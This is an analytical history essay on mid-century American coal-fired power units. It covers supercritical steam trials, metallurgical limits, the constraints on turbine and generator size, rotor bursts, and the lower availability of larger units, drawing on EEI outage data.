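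Comparisons with European plants also require care. American figures normally count all the heat released when the fuel burns, including the heat carried off by water vapor in the flue gas. European figures exclude that part, which makes the same plant look more efficient. Gülen reports a heat rate of 8,730 Btu per kWh for the Turk plant in Arkansas, the most efficient of its kind in the United States. That is an efficiency of 39% by the American convention and 42.4% by the European one.

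### Philo 6 and Eddystone 1

Two American utilities tested how far they could raise steam pressure and temperature. American Gas and Electric began studying the design of Philo 6 in 1952, when most engineers had never worked with steam above the critical pressure. The boiler made 675,000 pounds of steam an hour from water that entered at 525°F, according to ASME. The turbine was a conventional single-shaft machine running at 3,600 rpm, but almost everything around it was new, including the feed pump, startup system, controls and chemical water treatment.

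Water treatment mattered because a supercritical boiler has no drum. In a drum boiler, dissolved minerals collect in the drum, and operators can drain some of the water to remove them. In a once-through boiler, whatever is in the water ends up on the tube walls or the turbine blades. Scale inside a tube also insulates the metal from the water, so the metal runs hotter than its designer intended.

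Philo 6 was small enough, at 125 MW, that its owner could have tolerated its failure. The company ran it until the 1970s and later dismantled it.

Philadelphia Electric took a larger risk. Its Eddystone 1, which entered service in February 1960, was only the second supercritical unit in the country, but at 325 MW it had 2.6 times the output of the first. Its designers chose steam at 5,000 psi and 1,200°F, with two reheats to 1,050°F. Westinghouse supplied the turbine-generator and Combustion Engineering the boiler. ASME's *#226 Eddystone Station Unit #1* reports that M. W. Kellogg supplied the high-pressure piping and that the designers had to extrapolate from known values to get rules for the slow stretching of hot metal.

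The Eddystone unit achieved its main aim. ASME describes it as the most efficient in the nation at the time, and Yeh and Rubin credit it with the 1960 record of 40% efficiency, or a heat rate of about 8,530 Btu per kWh.

But Eddystone could not keep running at its design conditions. The main steam pipes and other thick parts were made of austenitic stainless steel, a type rich in chromium and nickel that stays strong at high temperatures. Repeated heating and cooling cracked some of these parts. The utility lowered the steam to about 4,700 psi and 1,130°F, and the unit ran at roughly those conditions for most of its life. By the method used above, lowering the temperature by 70°F reduced efficiency by only about half a percentage point, a small loss in exchange for less damage.

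Even after this reduction, few plants anywhere ran hotter. GlobalSpec lists a bulletin on a later experiment in which the owner, Japanese steelmakers and others tested new austenitic steels over long service in the Eddystone boiler. The unit was a success in that it lasted 51 years, until Exelon, the successor to Philadelphia Electric, retired it in 2011, but other utilities did not copy its temperature.

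### Creep, thermal stress and corrosion

Steel under a steady load at room temperature stretches slightly and then stops. Near 1,000°F it goes on stretching very slowly until it breaks, a process that engineers call creep. They commonly design hot parts to last 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running. Few tests last that long, so designers run shorter ones at higher temperatures and extrapolate. A standard rule for this, the Larson-Miller formula, treats the following quantity as constant for a given steel and stress:

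absolute temperature × (20 + log₁₀ of the hours to failure)

According to the formula, a part that lasts 100,000 hours at 1,000°F would last about 2,500 hours at 1,100°F, or less than four months. The designer can make the part thicker to reduce the stress, or pay for a stronger alloy.

Designers ordinarily used ferritic steel, which contains a few percent of chromium and molybdenum and served well at 1,000°F. For temperatures well above that, they turned to austenitic steels, whose nickel and chromium made them much more expensive. Even today's best austenitic tubing can be used only up to about 1,200°F, or perhaps 1,300°F, and higher temperatures require nickel-based alloys. Eddystone's designers were therefore already working near today's limit for austenitic steel.

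Thermal stress was another drawback of austenitic steel, besides its cost. When steam heats a pipe from the inside, the inner surface expands before the outer one, which puts stress on the metal. Austenitic steel expands about a third more per degree than ferritic steel and conducts heat roughly 40% less well, so at the same thickness and rate of heating it develops about twice the thermal stress.

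High pressure makes this worse. For the same diameter and metal strength, a pipe that holds twice the pressure needs a wall about twice as thick. At a steady rate of heating, the temperature difference across a wall grows with the square of its thickness, so doubling the thickness quadruples the difference. Operators can limit the stress by warming the unit up more slowly, but then every start takes longer and burns more fuel. Austenitic steel can be used fairly easily in thin superheater tubes, but it was unsuitable for the thick pipes and valves at Eddystone, at least given how the utility needed to run the unit.

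Corrosion is harder to assess. *Forward into the Past* says that the typical unit's steam temperature rose by 100°F from the 1950s to the 1960s, and that this increased corrosion fiftyfold. The paper takes the fiftyfold figure from Hirsh's history, gives no measurement to support it, and doesn't specify the alloy or fuel.

A basic problem with the claim is that the typical unit did not become 100°F hotter. The same paper also says that the shift to higher temperatures was mostly complete by 1957 and that little changed afterwards. Steam at 1,000°F remained the common design. Only the few units that went to 1,100°F or above had a 100°F increase.

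The size of the effect also looks too large for ordinary oxidation. The rate of a chemical reaction usually rises with temperature according to

rate ∝ e^(−E ÷ RT)

where *E* is the reaction's activation energy, *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. For the oxidation of steels, *E* is commonly between 150 and 300 kilojoules per mole. Going from 1,000°F to 1,100°F then speeds the reaction up by a factor of 4 to 17. A factor of 50 would need an activation energy of about 410.

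Corrosion could still increase fiftyfold in particular places. Coal ash contains compounds of sulfur with sodium, potassium and iron, some of which melt at these temperatures, and molten deposits attack steel much faster than dry ones. The number may also reflect damage in general, since creep life falls by a factor of about 40 over the same 100°F. The plant manager the paper quotes in support was complaining about stress corrosion cracking, which depends on contaminants in the water as well as on heat. The claim is best read as an engineer's impression that damage rose steeply, not as a figure to use in calculations.

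### What another percentage point was worth

Utilities could have accepted more expensive metal if it had saved enough fuel. A 600 MW unit with a capacity factor of 70% generates 3.68 billion kWh a year. Raising its efficiency from 38% to 39% saves 230 Btu of fuel per kWh, or about 850,000 million Btu a year. In the mid-1960s American utilities paid roughly 25 cents per million Btu for coal, so the saving was about $210,000 a year.

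To turn this into a purchase price, McNerney and colleagues' method spreads the cost of a plant over 30 equal annual payments. The share of the original cost due each year is

r(1 + r)³⁰ ÷ ((1 + r)³⁰ − 1)

where *r* is the interest rate. At 7% the share is 8.1%, so $210,000 a year can pay for $2.6 million of equipment, or a little over $4 per kW. TVA's plants at Colbert and Cumberland cost $124 and $158 per kW. A full percentage point of efficiency was therefore worth about 3% of the price of a plant.

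Raising the steam temperature from 1,000°F to 1,200°F would improve thermal efficiency by 1.3 percentage points, which would justify spending an extra $6 per kW. That had to cover the austenitic steel, the thicker pipes and any additional repairs for 30 years, so it is not surprising that utilities declined.

The value of higher efficiency depended heavily on the price of fuel, which varied widely among utilities. Rose and Joskow found that the highest average fuel cost among 144 utilities was more than three times the lowest in 1962 and almost four times in 1972. They put the expected fuel saving from each of the two advances in pressure, to 2,400 psi and then to supercritical steam, at only 2 to 5%. That saving was worth having where coal was expensive, but it made little difference at plants next to a mine, where coal was cheap.

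Cheap coal cannot be the whole explanation, because coal did not stay cheap. McNerney and colleagues find that fuel costs rose by 70% after inflation between 1970 and 1974, which should have made efficiency more attractive. But construction costs also rose, and had doubled by 1987. Much of that increase came from pollution controls and slower construction, so high-temperature parts did not necessarily double in price, but utilities had less money to spare for them. Yeh and Rubin report that builders in Europe and Japan, where coal cost more, went on to hotter and more efficient supercritical units.

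### The rise and retreat of supercritical units

Most utilities that bought supercritical units adopted the high pressure but not the extreme temperature. The usual design ran at about 3,500 psi and 1,000°F, no hotter than a conventional unit. Yeh and Rubin write that the supercritical boilers of the early 1960s ran at 4,500 psi and 1,150°F, but those were Philo's conditions.

Utilities adopted this version quickly once they began ordering very large machines. In 1962 and 1963 they committed to nearly 11,000 MW of large units, 70% of it supercritical, according to Yeh and Rubin. Philo 6 had then been running for five or six years and Eddystone 1 for two or three. Utilities therefore had very little operating experience with supercritical units, and none with units of the size they were buying.

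The problems appeared in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Boiler tubes cracked from fatigue and creep, and scale broke away from the tube walls and wore down the turbine nozzles. American coal made these problems worse because much of it was high in sulfur and sodium. Yeh and Rubin point out that European and Japanese units did not have to burn such coal. The American units ran at ordinary temperatures, so the last 100°F cannot explain most of their faults. The higher pressure, the lack of a drum and the size of the boilers are more likely causes.

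*Forward into the Past* reports that supercritical units made up 63% of new installations in 1970–74 but only 6% in 1981–82. Owners turned away from supercritical units earlier than these dates suggest, because a unit entered service five years or more after it was ordered. Many of the supercritical units installed in 1970–74 were therefore already under construction when the first faults appeared.

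Joskow and Rose (1984), in *The effects of technological change, experience and environmental regulation*, analyzed the construction costs of more than 400 coal units that entered service between 1960 and 1980. They concluded that large supercritical units had not been too expensive to build, and attributed the retreat from them to poor operating performance and much lower expectations of demand. These two causes are difficult to separate. Slower demand growth led utilities to order smaller units, for which supercritical steam had never been economical, so the supercritical share would have fallen even if the boilers had worked perfectly.

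Once steam temperatures and pressures stopped rising, building larger units was the remaining way to save fuel. A larger turbine loses a smaller share of its steam through the gaps around its blades, and a larger boiler loses a smaller share of its heat because it has less surface area for its volume. But these gains are small once a unit is reasonably big. *Forward into the Past* cites a 1978 study by Wills that found little further improvement in efficiency above 250 MW.

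Wills's finding is better evidence of what happened to the largest machines than the paper's own equation, which seems to conflict with it. The equation implies that doubling a plant's capacity cuts its fuel use per kilowatt-hour by almost 6%, but it assumes the same percentage saving from every doubling, so it could not have shown a plateau at 250 MW. It also describes whole plants, not single units.

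If Wills is right, the 27% saving that Ling's exponents implied for a 1,300 MW unit over a 200 MW one is too high. Without the fuel component, the saving falls to about 19%, all from construction and labor.

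## What limited the size of the turbine and generator themselves?

The tightest limit was at the cold end of the turbine, where the steam leaves for the condenser. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, identifies exhaust area as the main limit on the size of a condensing turbine. Exhaust area is the area of the ring that the last row of blades sweeps, multiplied by the number of exhausts.

A unit with twice the output needs roughly twice the steam. If the exhaust area stays the same, the steam has to leave twice as fast, and each pound carries away four times as much kinetic energy. At 650 feet per second, this loss is about 8 Btu per pound, compared with the roughly 600 Btu that the turbine extracts. At 1,300 feet per second, it is 34 Btu. The difference would lower the efficiency of a 38% efficient plant by about 1.6 percentage points, more than the plant could have gained from using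 1,200°F steam. The steam is also then close to the speed of sound, so the exhaust cannot pass much more of it.

### The pull on a turbine blade

A designer can enlarge the ring by making the last blades longer, but the shaft's rotation pulls outward on every blade with a force of

force = mass × (angular speed)² × radius

A 7-pound blade reportedly pulls on the rotor with a force of 33 tons at 3,600 rpm (377 radians per second). This implies that the blade is about 0.65 m from the axis, since 3.18 kg × 377² × 0.65 m is 294,000 newtons, or 33 short tons. The last row of blades in a large machine is farther out. Modern Power Systems gives a total exhaust area of 74.4 square meters for twelve exhausts with 33.5-inch blades, which puts the middle of each blade about 1.16 m from the axis. At that distance, each pound of steel pulls with a force of 8.4 tons.

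For a blade of constant thickness, the stress at the root works out as

stress = density × (angular speed)² × area of the ring ÷ 2π

The blade's length affects the stress only through the area of the ring. With a 33.5-inch blade, each ring has an area of 6.2 square meters, and the formula gives a stress of about 160,000 pounds per square inch (psi), more than ordinary blade steel can bear. Makers therefore taper the blade toward its tip, which can remove perhaps half the stress. They cannot taper it indefinitely, because the tip still has to work as an airfoil.

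Grid frequency also put American builders at a disadvantage. A two-pole machine turns at 3,600 rpm on the 60-hertz American grid, but at only 3,000 rpm on Europe's 50-hertz grids. The same blade is therefore under (3,600 ÷ 3,000)² = 1.44 times the stress in an American machine. For equal stress, an American exhaust could have only about 69% of the area of a European one.

### Ways to get more exhaust area

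The simplest solution was to add low-pressure casings. Anson writes that the smaller units in his study typically had two low-pressure sections and the largest had six, though he seems to count each half of a double-flow casing separately. Each extra casing lengthened the shaft and added bearings and blades. In an earlier report from the same year, *Availability of Fossil-Fired Steam Power Plants*, Anson (1977) describes the difficulty of aligning a shaft up to 150 feet long and spreading its weight evenly over the bearings.

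This approach reached its limit before 1,300 MW. Modern Power Systems calculates that a 3,600 rpm turbine of that size, with the blades of the 1960s and early 1970s, would have needed four double-flow low-pressure casings. Adding the high- and intermediate-pressure casings would have made six on one shaft, which the magazine calls a "monstrous caterpillar-like" machine.

Brown Boveri, a Swiss maker that later became part of Alstom, instead divided the casings between two shafts for the first 1,300 MW units, at Cumberland and Amos. One shaft carried the high-pressure casing and the other the intermediate-pressure casing, and each also carried two low-pressure casings. Both shafts turned at 3,600 rpm, and the last-stage blades were 30 inches long. The design avoided a very long shaft and a single 1,300 MW generator, but the buyer had to pay for two generators, two sets of bearings and a wider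 turbine hall.

A designer could also run the second shaft at half speed, as on Ravenswood 3. *Evolution of the Parsons Land Steam Turbine* (Horseman, 2019) compares machines using the rule that the output possible at a given stress varies with the inverse square of the speed. Halving the speed allows four times the output if every dimension doubles. Makers have not scaled up their machines that far. Modern Power Systems reports an area of 16.7 square meters per exhaust for later 1,800 rpm turbines with 52-inch blades, about 2.7 times the area at 3,600 rpm with 33.5-inch blades.

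The magazine considers a half-speed low-pressure shaft clearly better than Brown Boveri's arrangement, because it allows longer blades and so needs fewer casings. The high- and intermediate-pressure casings can stay on the fast shaft, where they are more efficient. But half-speed parts are bigger and need heavier machine tools, more factory space and more capital. Brown Boveri may have had good reason to avoid them, even if the resulting turbine was less elegant.

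### Longer blades

Longer blades eventually made some of these arrangements unnecessary, but they took time to develop. GE dates its 33.5-inch blade for 3,600 rpm to the late 1960s and later added a 40-inch titanium blade. MHPS, a Mitsubishi company, has since put 50-inch titanium blades into commercial service.

Steel is about 1.8 times as dense as titanium alloys and no stronger, so by the stress formula titanium blades allow about 1.8 times the exhaust area. But titanium alloys are expensive, hard to machine and sensitive to notches, so makers had to redesign the roots that hold the blades in the rotor. A survey for EPRI, the utilities' research institute, found that titanium blades were in standard production in the Soviet Union while American makers were still evaluating them for the last two rows.

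The Soviet blades made a large difference to turbine size. In 1979 a 1,200 MW single-shaft turbine with 47-inch titanium blades entered service at Kostroma. But it ran at 3,000 rpm, and by Horseman's rule an equally stressed machine at 3,600 rpm would produce only 833 MW. Comparing megawatts alone therefore makes American single-shaft machines look further behind than they were.

Even a blade that is strong enough may fail in other ways. Near the tip of a long blade the steam flow is supersonic, and water droplets wear away the metal. The blade also has natural frequencies at which it vibrates easily, and the passing steam pushes on it at regular intervals. Designers try to keep the frequency of these pushes away from the blade's natural frequencies, but a long, twisted blade can bend in many ways at once, and Anson calls the task "something of an art". When a design was wrong, the fault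 usually appeared in every machine that used it. The maker then had to open each turbine, fit new blades and rebalance the rotor.

At very low load, steam can swirl backward through the last rows of blades and shake them. According to Modern Power Systems, this probably broke blades in 2006 at Hamaoka 5, a Japanese nuclear unit with 52-inch blades. In an older unit at the same plant, which had 43-inch blades, the swirl did not reach the corresponding row. Hamaoka 5 ran at 1,800 rpm, so slower rotation had not removed the problem.

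### Cooling the generator

The generator had its own version of the blade problem. Its output is roughly proportional to

rotor diameter² × rotor length × speed × magnetic field × current per inch of circumference

The grid fixed the speed, and the iron can carry only so strong a field. A longer rotor bends and vibrates more easily. A wider one is under more stress, because the stress at the center of a solid steel cylinder is about

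0.41 × density × (angular speed × radius)²

The surface of a 40-inch rotor at 3,600 rpm already moves at about 430 miles per hour. Widening the rotor to 44 inches at the same rpm raises the stress by 21%.

The remaining option was to raise the current. Doubling the current quadruples the heat in the windings, so makers could raise it only as fast as they improved the cooling. They used hydrogen because it conducts heat much better than air and creates far less drag on the rotor. At first the gas flowed around the insulated conductors. In 1951 Westinghouse introduced the inner cooling that Simpson described, which sends the hydrogen through hollow conductors instead. The company's first generator with inner cooling in both windings entered service in 1954.

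By November 1964, the largest inner-cooled machine Westinghouse had shipped was rated at 535 megavolt-amperes (MVA), and ratings were again nearing a practical limit, according to Westinghouse Engineer. MVA is the usual measure of a generator's capacity, and real output in megawatts is typically 85 to 90% of the MVA rating.

Part of the difficulty was that cooling gas entered the rotor at both ends and left in the middle, so a longer rotor was harder to cool. Westinghouse's engineers fitted barriers in the gap between rotor and stator to divide the rotor into zones, each with its own supply of fresh gas. Five zones allowed 68% more current in the same rotor winding. The engineers also doubled the stacks of cooling ducts in the stator coils. With these changes, they expected a single 3,600 rpm generator to reach 750 MVA with a rotor no bigger than those already in service. Westinghouse had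 five orders, the largest for 733 MVA. A larger rotor, higher gas pressure or a separate high-pressure supply for the stator could raise the rating to 1,100 MVA.

Better cooling alone could not have raised the rating much further. The engineers calculated the rating of an ideal generator, with a perfect coolant and no copper lost to ducts. With a 40-inch rotor and the performance they required, it came to slightly over 1,000 MVA, or around 900 MW. The main limits were now efficiency and transient reactance, which affects how well a generator stays in step with the grid after a disturbance. Looser requirements would have allowed a somewhat higher rating, but still far below 1,300 MW.

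The alternative to hydrogen was water, which carries away far more heat than the same volume of gas. Westinghouse calculated that water-cooled stator coils would add little to the rating of its improved hydrogen design. But it was defending its own system, and the result depended on its new coil with two stacks of ducts. Some large units had hydrogen-cooled stators and others had water-cooled ones.

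Cooling with hydrogen or water made the generator harder to keep running. A 1,000 MW generator that is 98.5% efficient produces 15 MW of heat, and the windings can overheat quickly if the coolant stops flowing. Hydrogen can burn or explode when it mixes with air, so the shaft needs seals where it passes through the casing. Water cooling needs pumps, coolers and many joints, and a small leak can short-circuit a winding. Anson attributes the lower reliability of large generators mainly to these additional parts.

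Slower rotation eased the problem here too. At 1,800 rpm, a rotor can be twice as wide as at 3,600 rpm for the same stress, and it then produces about twice the power even at the same length.

### Forgings and rotor bursts

A generator rotor body is a single piece of forged steel. The calculations above assume that the steel is sound throughout, which is hardest to guarantee in the largest pieces. The center of a big ingot cools last, and impurities collect there and toward the top. A solid rotor is also under the most stress at its center.

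On March 18, 1956, a generator rotor at Pacific Gas and Electric's Pittsburg plant in California burst at 3,920 rpm, during a test of the device that shuts the turbine down when it runs too fast. The rotor belonged to a 125 MW unit less than two years old. *Investigation of the Generator Rotor Burst at the Pittsburg Station* (DeForest, Grobel and colleagues, 1957) says it split lengthwise "like a log". The stator contained the pieces, and the unit ran again four months later with a replacement generator.

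The authors worked for GE, which had built the machine. The steel mill had started with a 249,000-pound ingot, cut off the top 35% and the bottom 10% to remove the worst metal, and delivered a forging that weighed about 95,000 pounds. Samples of the steel exceeded the specification. An ultrasonic test had found only two faint echoes near where the fracture later began, and GE's inspectors took them for bits of slag no bigger than a dime.

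The fracture had started from a flaw 2 inches wide and 5 inches long, almost on the axis. GE learned why the test had missed it by re-examining the rotor of Pittsburg's third unit, which gave a stronger echo after two years of service than it had before. A core drilled from that rotor contained a thin sheet of manganese silicate about 1.5 by 8 inches. Such a sheet can transmit sound well where it is firmly bonded to the steel, so a large flaw may give a weaker echo than a small crack.

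The stress at the center of the burst rotor was only 24,000 psi, less than a third of the stress at which the steel would begin to deform permanently. The formula for a plain cylinder gives 20,000 psi, and most of the other 4,000 psi presumably came from the copper windings, which add weight without adding strength. The steel could not tolerate a flaw even at this stress because it was too cold. The steel near the flaw became tough only at around 210°F, and the rotor was at about 85°F when it burst.

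Fracture theory relates the stress that a brittle material can bear to the size of the flaw:

breaking stress = toughness ÷ √(π × half the flaw's width)

A flaw twice as wide therefore lowers the breaking stress by about 30%. For a larger rotor to be as safe as a small one, its steel has to be at least as clean, even though it comes from a bigger ingot. Tests on small pieces can also overstate the strength of a large rotor. DeForest and colleagues broke notched bars from 3/16 inch to 3 inches square and found that the thicker bars failed at lower stress.

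The remedies made rotors more expensive but did not require them to be smaller. Steelmakers began to pour ingots in a vacuum, which removed hydrogen and left cleaner metal. GE tested new alloys and heat treatments on about thirty full-sized rotors. It also advised utilities to warm the larger and more highly stressed rotors to about 150°F before bringing them to full speed, which lengthened each start.

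Older forgings stayed in service. On June 19, 1974, a turbine rotor at TVA's Gallatin 2 in Tennessee burst at about 3,400 rpm during a cold start, after 106,000 hours of operation. It broke into about thirty large pieces, some of which hit the boiler building. Nitta and Kobayashi's *Burst of Steam Turbine Rotor in Fossil Power Plant* traces the failure to a cluster of manganese sulfide in an ingot from 1954. A crack had slowly grown from the cluster through creep and repeated heating, while long service had made the steel more brittle.

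The Gallatin rotor had a hole along its axis, which makers drilled to find and remove bad metal. Even a very narrow hole doubles the peak stress, so drilling helps only if it removes the flaws. An ultrasonic inspection from inside the hole could have found the cluster of flaws. After earlier failures, the industry had required this inspection for rotors heat-treated at 1,100°C. Makers had since lowered the temperature to 955°C, partly to prevent such failures, and rotors treated at the lower temperature, including Gallatin's, were exempt.

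Neither accident can explain why units stopped growing. The Pittsburg burst came 17 years before Cumberland, and the record size rose about sixfold in between. Gallatin 2 was only 225 MW, and it failed after the unit that made the last big increase in size was already in service. EPRI estimated that major rotor failures happened once in several thousand turbine-years, or once every several years in a fleet of 1,000 turbines. Failures that rare gave buyers little reason to choose smaller turbines, though they did justify inspecting rotors.

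### The boiler and the railroad

A boiler's furnace heats much of its water through tubes in its walls, and widening the furnace adds volume faster than it adds wall. This geometry made large boilers cheap, but it also left them short of surface for absorbing heat. Extra height adds wall and volume in the same proportion, so designers increased the height of furnaces faster than their width. This raised the cost of the steel frame and made repairs harder to reach. But crews assembled boilers on site from tubing and panels, so boilers had no part that, like a turbine's spinning blades, had to grow with the whole machine.

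Shipping, one of the obstacles Simpson lists, affected the generator most because its stator is usually the heaviest single piece. Cumberland and Amos are both on navigable rivers, so barges can deliver heavy parts, and their two-shaft design split the generating capacity between two smaller generators. Utilities at sites without barge access had to pay for more assembly work or buy a smaller unit.

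### Which limits ruled out a larger machine?

Around 1970, the strength of steel ruled out a 1,300 MW turbine-generator on a single 3,600 rpm shaft. A turbine with six casings in a row might just have been possible, but a single generator of that output almost certainly was not. Modern Power Systems dates the first 1,000 MW single-shaft machines at that speed to the early 2000s, about thirty years after Cumberland.

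Nothing in the turbine or generator ruled out a larger unit that used two shafts or ran at a slower speed. Half-speed nuclear turbines of 1,550 MW were running in France by the late 1990s. The other limits, including forging quality, cooling, boiler height and shipping, all had solutions, but these added expense or reduced reliability.

Using two shafts weakened the case for larger units, because two generators cost about the same per kilowatt as one of the same size. If Cumberland's two shafts shared the load about equally, each of its generators was about 650 MW. Modern Power Systems describes the same effect for whole plants, whose cost per kilowatt hardly falls near the largest size available and can rise.

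The direct loss was small, however. By Simpson's three-quarters law, doubling a turbine-generator from 650 to 1,300 MW should have cut its cost per kilowatt by 16%. But the turbine-generator was only about a tenth of a plant's cost, so losing that entire saving would have made the plant less than 2% more expensive.

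## Why did larger units break down more often and stay out of service longer?

Makers got past most of the limits on size by adding casings, bearings and cooling systems, all of which could fail. From 1964 to 1973, American fossil-fired units of 60–89 MW could run 91.7% of the time, but units of 600 MW and over could run only 72.9% of the time.

| Unit size (MW) | Forced outage rate | Availability |
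|---|---|---|
| 60–89 | 2.0% | 91.7% |
| 90–129 | 3.5% | 88.3% |
| 130–199 | 3.3% | 89.0% |
| 200–389 | 4.9% | 85.9% |
| 390–599 | 8.9% | 79.6% |
| 600 and over | 16.5% | 72.9% |

These figures come from the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), the trade association of investor-owned utilities. Don Anson used EEI's records for both of his 1977 reports. For the June report, he examined why units over 600 MW failed, using ten years of outage records and six meetings with engineers and managers from 32 utilities. The meetings were informal and confidential, and he admitted that many presentations contained "more opinions than facts". For the November report, he compared three size classes above 200 MW by boiler type, fuel, age and duty, using specially compiled EEI data for 1970–74. He ran no strict statistical tests, partly because some groups were small.

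Breakdowns account for nearly all of the difference in time out of service between the two largest classes in the table. Units of 390–599 MW spent an average of 1,059 hours a year in scheduled outages, and units over 600 MW spent 1,055. Forced outages averaged 654 hours a year for the smaller class and 1,133 for the larger.

EEI's records leave out publicly owned utilities, so TVA's very large units at Paradise and Cumberland are missing. The top size class also combines 600 MW units with 1,300 MW ones, and its median size was about 800 MW. The records are therefore good evidence that big units were less reliable than small ones, but weak evidence about the very largest. They are also weak evidence about why units failed, since the National Regulatory Research Institute (NRRI 1979) concluded that none of the existing databases had enough information to determine the fundamental causes of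 outages.

### More parts that can stop the unit

If a unit's boiler, turbine or generator fails, the other two have to stop. Engineers call this a series system. If a unit has *n* essential parts, each able to run for a share *p* of the time, and they fail independently, then

availability = pⁿ

Suppose a unit needs all of its parts to run, and each part is available 99.5% of the time. A unit with 30 parts is then available 86% of the time, and a unit with 60 is available 74% of the time, even though each part is just as reliable. These part counts are invented, but the resulting availabilities are close to the real figures for units of 200–389 MW and over 600 MW, respectively. Doubling the number of essential parts would be enough to explain the gap.

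Some parts did multiply roughly in this way. A boiler's total tube length grows roughly in proportion to the steam it makes, and so does the risk of a tube leak. Going from two low-pressure sections to six tripled the number of rows of long blades that could break, and added bearings.

If the number of essential parts had grown in proportion to output, availability would have fallen from 85.9% for a typical 300 MW unit to 0.859^(800/300), or 67%, at 800 MW. It was actually 72.9%, partly because some parts grew in size rather than number. For example, a large turbine still had only one high-pressure casing.

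Operators also reduced total outage time by doing several repairs at once. Anson's June report cites a rule from the engineers Gall and Musick that estimates a unit's total outage time by adding the boiler's total outage time, the forced outages of everything else and a small constant. For units over 600 MW this gives 17% + 7% + 1.5%, or 25.5%, close to the 27.1% that utilities reported. Scheduled turbine and generator outages add little to the total because crews mostly worked on those machines while the boiler was down.

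Not every failure stopped the unit. Large boilers had several fans, feed pumps and coal pulverizers working side by side, and losing one usually meant running at reduced power. Boilers over 600 MW had about 49 forced partial outages a year and about nine full ones. Availability doesn't count these partial losses, so it overstates how well large units performed.

### Were the repairs longer?

Large machines took longer to reach and take apart. Crews had to let a large turbine cool and then unbolt its casing in a careful sequence to avoid distorting it, which took three to six days. Reassembly needed the same care. A boiler tube failure also typically kept a unit out of service for three to six days, because workers had to drain and cool the boiler and often put up scaffolding inside the furnace.

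Anson's November data suggest that large units lost more time mostly because they broke down more often, rather than because each breakdown lasted much longer. From 1970 to 1974, boilers in the 200–389 MW class averaged about 6.4 forced outages a year, lasting 52 hours each. Boilers over 600 MW averaged about 10.4, lasting 57 hours each, so they lost nearly 80% more time in total.

Turbines followed a similar pattern. Forced outages rose from about one a year to between two and three, with no sign that each one took longer. The comparison is rough because Anson rounds these counts to whole numbers. It also omits scheduled outages, when utilities often replaced blades. Utilities tended to stagger major overhauls, opening one or two turbine sections at a time, so a machine with five casings had to stop more often than one with three.

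### What failed

To rank the causes, Anson's June report assigned a cost of $4,000 to each hour of forced outage and $1,000 to each hour of scheduled outage. The forced rate is about $100,000 a day, the bottom of the $100,000 to $300,000 range that utilities quoted for replacement power. Anson applied these rates to 100 units over 600 MW, slightly more than were then running, and got a total of at least $750 million a year. He noted that this could be too low by a factor of two.

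| Equipment | Forced outage hours a year, 390–599 MW | Forced outage hours a year, 600 MW and over | Estimated yearly cost, 100 units over 600 MW | Costliest specific problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler | 372 | 572 | $364 million | Furnace-wall tubes ($52 million), superheater tubes ($40 million) |
| Turbine | 159 | 213 | $171 million | Blades ($32 million), vibration ($26 million), bearings ($21 million) |
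| Generator | 57 | 267 | $149 million | Seals ($34 million) |
| Condenser, pumps and other | 70 | 99 | $92 million | Condenser ($44 million), feed pumps and their drives ($39 million) |

The boiler was the biggest problem in both classes, mainly because of its tubes. In an average large unit, failures of furnace-wall tubes forced a shutdown 1.5 times a year, for 81 hours each time. Failures of tubes in the superheater, which raises the steam to its final temperature, forced a shutdown 0.84 times a year, for 115 hours each time. Tube failures of all kinds kept the average unit out of service about 2.8% of the time, but some utilities that Anson met reported 15%, and 5 to 10% seemed common.

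The tubes failed for many reasons. Impurities in the fuel corroded them, and the jets that cleaned soot off the furnace walls blasted them with ash. Some overheated, and others tore at their supports, partly because builders had begun to weld neighboring tubes into a rigid wall. Ash could also do damage by piling up. At one 600 MW boiler, workers removed 1,700 tons of it from the space above the furnace and had to replace the floor there.

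Turbine failures were rarer but took much longer to fix. A blade failure forced a large unit out of service about once every 17 years, for an average of 30 days. More than half of the utilities at the meetings had experienced broken low-pressure blades, usually in the last two rows. The records probably understate the problem, because utilities often filed blade and bearing failures under "vibration" and made many blade repairs during scheduled outages.

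They also left out some accidents. Eight utilities told Anson that water had flowed back into a turbine, where it can break blades or crack the rotor. Four of these incidents put units out of service for a total of 15,000 hours. EEI's figures for 1964–73 contain no such cases because EEI did not collect information on them before 1972.

### A few very long generator outages

The generator contributed more than the boiler to the gap between the two largest classes, adding 210 hours of forced outage a year compared with the boiler's 200. But the generator averages depend on a small number of accidents. Stator windings failed about twice in the 203 unit-years that EEI recorded for units over 600 MW. Each failure lasted about 1,500 hours, so the two together added about 15 hours a year to the class average. Seal failures were more common, at about one per unit every ten years, and each took roughly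 five weeks to repair.

Anson reported in his November summary that forced outage rates for generators over 600 MW were about 30 times those for generators of 200–389 MW. The ratio matches his figures for units less than ten years old, but it is not a stable measure of the effect of size. His yearly figures for nearly the whole sample average about 195 hours of forced outage for the large generators and 32 for the small ones, a ratio of about six. In 1974, the large generators lost less time than the small ones, 37 hours compared with 71.

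The large generators relied on more elaborate cooling, which is a good engineering reason to expect some difference in reliability. The evidence supports a real weakness in the early large machines, but not a fixed thirtyfold, or even sixfold, difference between large and small units.

### How much of the difference was due to supercritical steam?

Large units were also more likely to be supercritical, newly designed, and built to a tight price. In a simple table of availability by size, the effects of all these factors appear to be effects of size.

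Anson's November report makes it possible to look at boiler type separately. Drum boilers are all subcritical, and most large once-through boilers are supercritical.

| Unit size (MW) | Drum: availability | Drum: forced outage rate | Once-through: availability | Once-through: forced outage rate | Once-through share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–389 | 84.4% | 5.6% | 75.8% | 12.5% | 11% |
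| 390–599 | 79.7% | 8.5% | 77.0% | 11.9% | 52% |
| 600 and over | 74.8% | 14.6% | 72.6% | 16.2% | 77% |

Drum units, which use subcritical steam, were steadily less reliable at larger sizes, so supercritical steam cannot explain the whole decline. Once-through units were unreliable at every size, though the middle size class was slightly more reliable than the smallest. Perl's (1982) study of coal units, which Borum summarizes, similarly found that supercritical units were less available than comparable subcritical ones, but that their availability was roughly constant across sizes.

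The table also gives a rough estimate of how much boiler type mattered. With both types combined, availability falls by 10.4 percentage points from the smallest class to the largest. If the small units had used once-through boilers as often as the large ones did, their average availability would have been 5.7 points lower, removing more than half of the gap. But some of the small once-through units were early experiments, so this estimate probably exaggerates the effect of boiler type.

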